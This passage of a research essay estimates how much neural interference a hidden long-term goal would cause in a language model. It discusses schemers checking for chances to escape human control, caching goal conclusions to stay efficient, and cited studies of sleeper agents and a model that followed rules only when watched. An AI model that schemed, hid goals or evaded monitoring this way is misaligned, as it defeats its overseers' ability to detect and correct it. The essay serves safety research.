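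The goal could instead send signals too weak to cross the thresholds of idle circuits, so that only circuits that were already active would respond. But each shared neuron belongs to about 30 circuits, and the signals meant for them add up. If the goal pushed every circuit by 0.02 in the same direction, each shared neuron would receive a push of 0.6, which is above the 0.25 at which the switches in the hand-built rotation network start to respond. Pushes with random signs would add up to only about 0.11.

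Reading from other circuits has a similar limit. The readout of an idle circuit has noise with variance of about zd/D, or 0.005. A goal neuron that added up the readouts of 100 idle circuits would receive noise with variance 0.5, so the typical error would be about 70 percent of a normal signal. The goal circuit would need thresholds on these inputs or could read only a few circuits.

An always-on goal therefore causes the least interference if it reads only a few inputs and mainly adjusts circuits that are already running. A goal that regularly starts new computations causes more, wherever its own neurons are.

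### A constant signal that biases can cancel

A goal such as "help as many people as possible" stays the same from one token to the next. If its signal is also constant, biases can cancel the signal's interference with neurons it isn't supposed to influence, just as they can for a steering vector that is present during training.

After that, only the signal's variation interferes. Suppose the signal averages 1 and typically varies by 0.2. The square of 0.2 is 0.04, so the added noise variance with shared neurons falls from about 20 percent to 0.8 percent. Dedicated neurons would still be the better option, at 0.2 percent. Biases would be better only if the signal typically varied by less than 0.1.

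A signal that never varies carries no information about the text. Training could produce the same behaviour by changing the biases of the circuits that the signal influences, and then no goal circuit would have to run. The goal would exist only as a tendency built into the parameters.

Belrose and Pope defend a related view, which they call goal reductionism. They expect a model to learn many heuristics that are active in different contexts, and people may or may not describe the result as a goal. If they are right, a model could behave as if it had a long-term goal without any single circuit whose interference we could calculate.

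A separate goal signal would still be useful in a model that sometimes has to switch goals, such as when it changes characters, because one signal could change many circuits at once. But that signal would differ from text to text, so it would interfere.

### A goal that is active only when relevant

Most text gives a long-term goal nothing to do. If a shared circuit is active on a fraction q of tokens, it adds q/z to the noise variance on average. This has two break-even points:

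- At q = z/T, or one token in 1,000, the average running cost equals the cost of storing the circuit.
- At about q = 2dz/D, or one token in 100, the average running cost equals the cost of giving the circuit dedicated neurons.

A circuit that is active on one token in 10,000 adds little more interference than an idle one. If it is active on one token in ten, the network performs better if the circuit has its own neurons.

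The model has to detect when the goal is relevant. If it already computes a feature that indicates this, such as whether the text is about AI training, the goal circuit can apply its own threshold to that feature, and nothing extra has to run. A separate switch, like the on-indicators in the rotation network, would add its own noise.

Some triggers require a judgement that the model would not otherwise make. Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to keep checking whether it could escape human control or take power. A model may easily notice that scheming serves its goal, but it may find it much harder to recognise a real opportunity if developers monitor it closely and test it with fake ones. A model that put too much effort into checking would do worse at its task, and training would penalise it.

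The check could have two stages, with a small circuit that tests every token for signs of an opportunity and starts a larger check only when it detects some. Suppose the larger check uses 100 shared circuits and runs on one token in 1,000. It adds an average of 2 percent to the noise variance, but on the tokens where it runs, the variance is 21 times the normal level, so the model would probably do badly at its ordinary task there. The average also understates the harm if errors grow out of control above some level of activity, as they did in the rotation network.

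### Holding a goal and reasoning about it

Carlsmith's estimate covers reasoning about a goal, which means working out what the goal implies for the current text. That reasoning takes many steps, but holding the goal, which means keeping a signal available to other circuits, can cause more interference.

In Carlsmith's example, 10,000 steps in 1,000 layers make ten steps per layer, so the reasoning about the goal takes about one layer. A shared circuit that is active in only one layer adds 20 percent to that layer's noise variance, but only 0.02 percent to the total over 1,000 layers. If the circuit then keeps its conclusion active through the remaining layers, it adds about 20 percent to the total. (These percentages don't depend on how many circuits the network stores, although a network this deep could store far fewer than 5,000 before the noise drowned the signal.)

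Holding a conclusion is also easier to isolate than the reasoning behind it. A conclusion such as "do well on this task" may fit into one reserved direction of the residual stream, where it persists from layer to layer and adds almost no noise to other features. Reasoning needs more neurons and may use different circuits for each text, so reserving space for it would take more of the network's capacity.

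Reasoning may also compete for a scarcer resource, the model's workspace. People can use only a small fraction of their brain activity for deliberate reasoning, such as planning what to buy for a recipe, while most processing happens without their knowledge. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from this observation and proposes that language models also have a workspace for such reasoning. If a model needs this workspace to reason about a long-term goal, it may have less of it for the task. A goal that only biases automatic processing would avoid this competition.

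Reasoning within a forward pass is limited by depth too. Belrose and Pope describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, and doubt that such networks could easily carry out the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a 2025 essay, says powerful scheming probably needs more sequential steps than current models have in one forward pass. If so, a model would have to do most of this reasoning across many tokens, and only a small part of the goal could run inside every pass.

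### Caching the conclusion

Attention lets a transformer reuse results it computed at earlier positions. If a model worked out what its goal implied once every 1,000 tokens and stored the conclusion, that reasoning would cause a thousandth as much interference on average as it would if it ran on every token. Caching wouldn't remove the interference from holding the conclusion, because the model would still have to bring it into the residual stream of each later token that used it.

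Models that reason in writing can instead write about their goal. While a model does this, the goal is the topic of the text, so the circuits for it do not have to run alongside an unrelated task. Adding fifty tokens about the goal to a 10,000-token chain of reasoning makes the chain 0.5 percent longer. Anyone who monitors the text could also read those tokens.

The model could also cache the conclusion in its weights. Carlsmith thinks "do well in training" would be easier to cache than the answer to "is now the time to act?", because that answer keeps changing.

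Caching a goal's conclusion in the weights can make the goal unnecessary. Carlsmith notes that once the cached conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. This could happen even if the goal caused little interference. The training signal doesn't reinforce a circuit that never affects the output, and weight decay, a common part of training that steadily shrinks weights, would tend to erase it. To survive for long, a goal probably has to be active often enough to be useful in training, or share its weights with circuits that are.

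### Reusing what the model already knows

A language model already represents people, plans and consequences because it has to predict text about them. A goal could point to these representations instead of needing its own knowledge of the world, which is why Carlsmith expects a complicated goal to need few extra parameters.

Belrose and Pope object that a general-purpose planner with a swappable goal takes a lot of capacity, because it has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal but might matter for another. However, a language model may already keep much of this information, because predicting varied text requires knowledge of how people pursue many different goals, whether or not the model has a goal of its own.

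Reusing existing circuits for a goal saves storage, but it avoids extra interference only if those circuits would be active anyway. A model with the goal of pleasing its user can use what it has already computed about the user's request, but a model with a goal about its own future influence may have to run circuits for servers and company policy while it writes a recipe. If this activates five additional circuits in the example network, the noise variance doubles.

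Dedicated neurons would create more noise than sharing the existing circuits in this case. Suppose the goal might need any of 500 circuits but uses only five on a given token. Separate copies of all 500 would take 5,000 neurons, half the layer, and would quadruple the noise variance among the remaining circuits, while sharing would only double it.

As in the multitasking experiments, the goal would also conflict with the task if both needed the same circuit for different content. An always-on goal therefore causes the least interference when it concerns the same things as the task. A general wish to be helpful would cause less than a secret plan that the model worked on in parallel.

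### Whether training would notice

Even if pursuing a long-term goal on every token makes a model less efficient, the difference might be too small to affect which model training produces. Carlsmith calls this slack. A saving of 0.1 percent of computation or 0.0001 percent of parameters matters only if training optimises hard enough to be sensitive to it. Other choices, such as how much written reasoning a model is allowed or how early training stops, could easily have larger effects.

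By this standard, 20 percent more noise is a substantial drawback, but 0.2 percent may not be. According to the fit by Liu and colleagues, losing 0.1 percent of a model's width would raise the size-dependent part of its loss by about 0.09 percent.

Small effects can still add up during training. An always-on circuit interferes on every example, so its interference pushes the weights in a fairly constant direction, while the random differences between batches partly cancel. Over N steps, the total constant push grows in proportion to N and the total random push only in proportion to √N. If the constant push at each step is a hundredth the size of the random one, its total overtakes the random total after about 10,000 steps.

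This push might not remove the goal. Gradient descent changes weights in whatever way reduces the loss, and moving the circuit from shared to dedicated neurons would eliminate 99 percent of the noise it adds without changing what it does. Training could separate a goal circuit from other circuits much as it separated frequent features in Elhage and colleagues' toy models.

The circuit could also start weak. Interference grows with the square of a circuit's activation, so a new circuit at a tenth of normal strength would add only 0.2 percent to the noise variance, even with shared neurons. The rest of the network could adapt as the circuit grew. But the circuit would grow only if it improved the model's performance or if something else in training favoured it.

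*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the burden of extra reasoning hardly matters for models that reason in writing. It proposes an experiment in which a model starts each chain of reasoning with a short passage of scheming. The essay gives a 75 percent probability that the passage would survive as much reinforcement learning as the early reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, even with a mild penalty on length. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at a task, and the essay expects the passage to remain because training leaves room for some inefficiency and the model would rarely try alternatives.

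The essay nevertheless lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25 percent to about 15 percent for the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold. The main reasons are that reasoning models learn most of what they know from human text, which rarely contains helpful agents that are secretly scheming, and that they learn comparatively little during reinforcement learning. These reasons have little to do with the burden of running a long-term goal on every token.

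Speed plays an indirect part in the essay's argument. The same weights produce a model's short answers and its long chains of reasoning, so a model that behaves well when it has no time to scheme is more likely to behave well when it has time. Interference could matter in a similar way. It might make a goal less likely to run in every forward pass, and the habits training forms in those passes could carry over to written reasoning.

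In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the one the essay proposes. They trained a model to have a long-term goal of its own, helping as many people as possible over time, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only good work and obedience to company rules. The goal-driven behaviour remained after the reinforcement learning, and the model became more likely to follow the rules only when someone was watching.

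In these runs the two policies earned the same reward, because the model was always observed during this stage. Only some other disadvantage, such as interference or longer reasoning, could have favoured plain obedience, and any such disadvantage was too weak to do so in 20 training steps. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues say that 20 steps cannot show the long-run outcome, and in some runs the dependence on observation was already starting to weaken.

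### Capability scores of models with hidden objectives

If an always-on goal interfered heavily with other circuits, a model with such a goal should do worse on ordinary tests than a comparable model without one. Researchers have built many models suitable for this comparison, called model organisms, by training in a trait they want to study.

Many of these projects did not publish the necessary scores. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists what 11 earlier projects measured, and only four of them reported scores on tests of knowledge. Marks and colleagues' 2025 study of auditing hidden objectives is one of the closest to the question, but it reported only how reliably the model showed the intended behaviour. AuditBench, a later collection of such models, did the same. Hubinger and colleagues did test the capabilities of their "sleeper agents", models that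 behave badly when they see a trigger, and found mixed changes of 1 to 6 percent.

Three more recent projects found small differences or none:

- The model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained kept nearly the same knowledge score and the same accuracy in predicting ordinary text at every stage. Its preferences became somewhat less consistent.
- *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports scores close to the original model's for a model that hides its ability to find difficult security flaws.
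- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports slightly lower scores than the original model's, but training also made the model's answers much shorter.

These results are evidence against large, unavoidable interference, such as interference that would noticeably damage a model as soon as it acquired a goal. They provide much less evidence about a circuit that is always on. Sleeper agents and models that hide an ability need their special behaviour only in certain situations, so the circuits for it could be idle during an ordinary test. The model with the long-term goal often reasoned about it in writing, but may not have done so while answering general-knowledge questions.

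The tests are also too coarse to detect a small drop in accuracy. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* used 100 questions for most of its tests. For a model that answers 80 percent correctly, the margin of error is then about 8 percentage points either way. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two models with independent errors would take about 1.2 million questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces this number, but 100 would still be far too few.

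Further training of any kind can damage a model, so a drop in scores would not necessarily come from the goal. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave their control model far less additional training than the model with the goal, so comparing the two would not isolate the goal's effect.

Wang and colleagues gave medical models hidden biases about patients' sex, age or race. They trained some models to imitate biased answers and others to prefer biased answers to unbiased ones. Both methods installed the biases, but the models trained by imitation lost considerably more of their general medical accuracy. They also blended the weights of one biased model with those of the original. Moving a fifth of the way back towards the original had no detectable effect on how often the model showed its bias, and its medical accuracy recovered as the blending continued.
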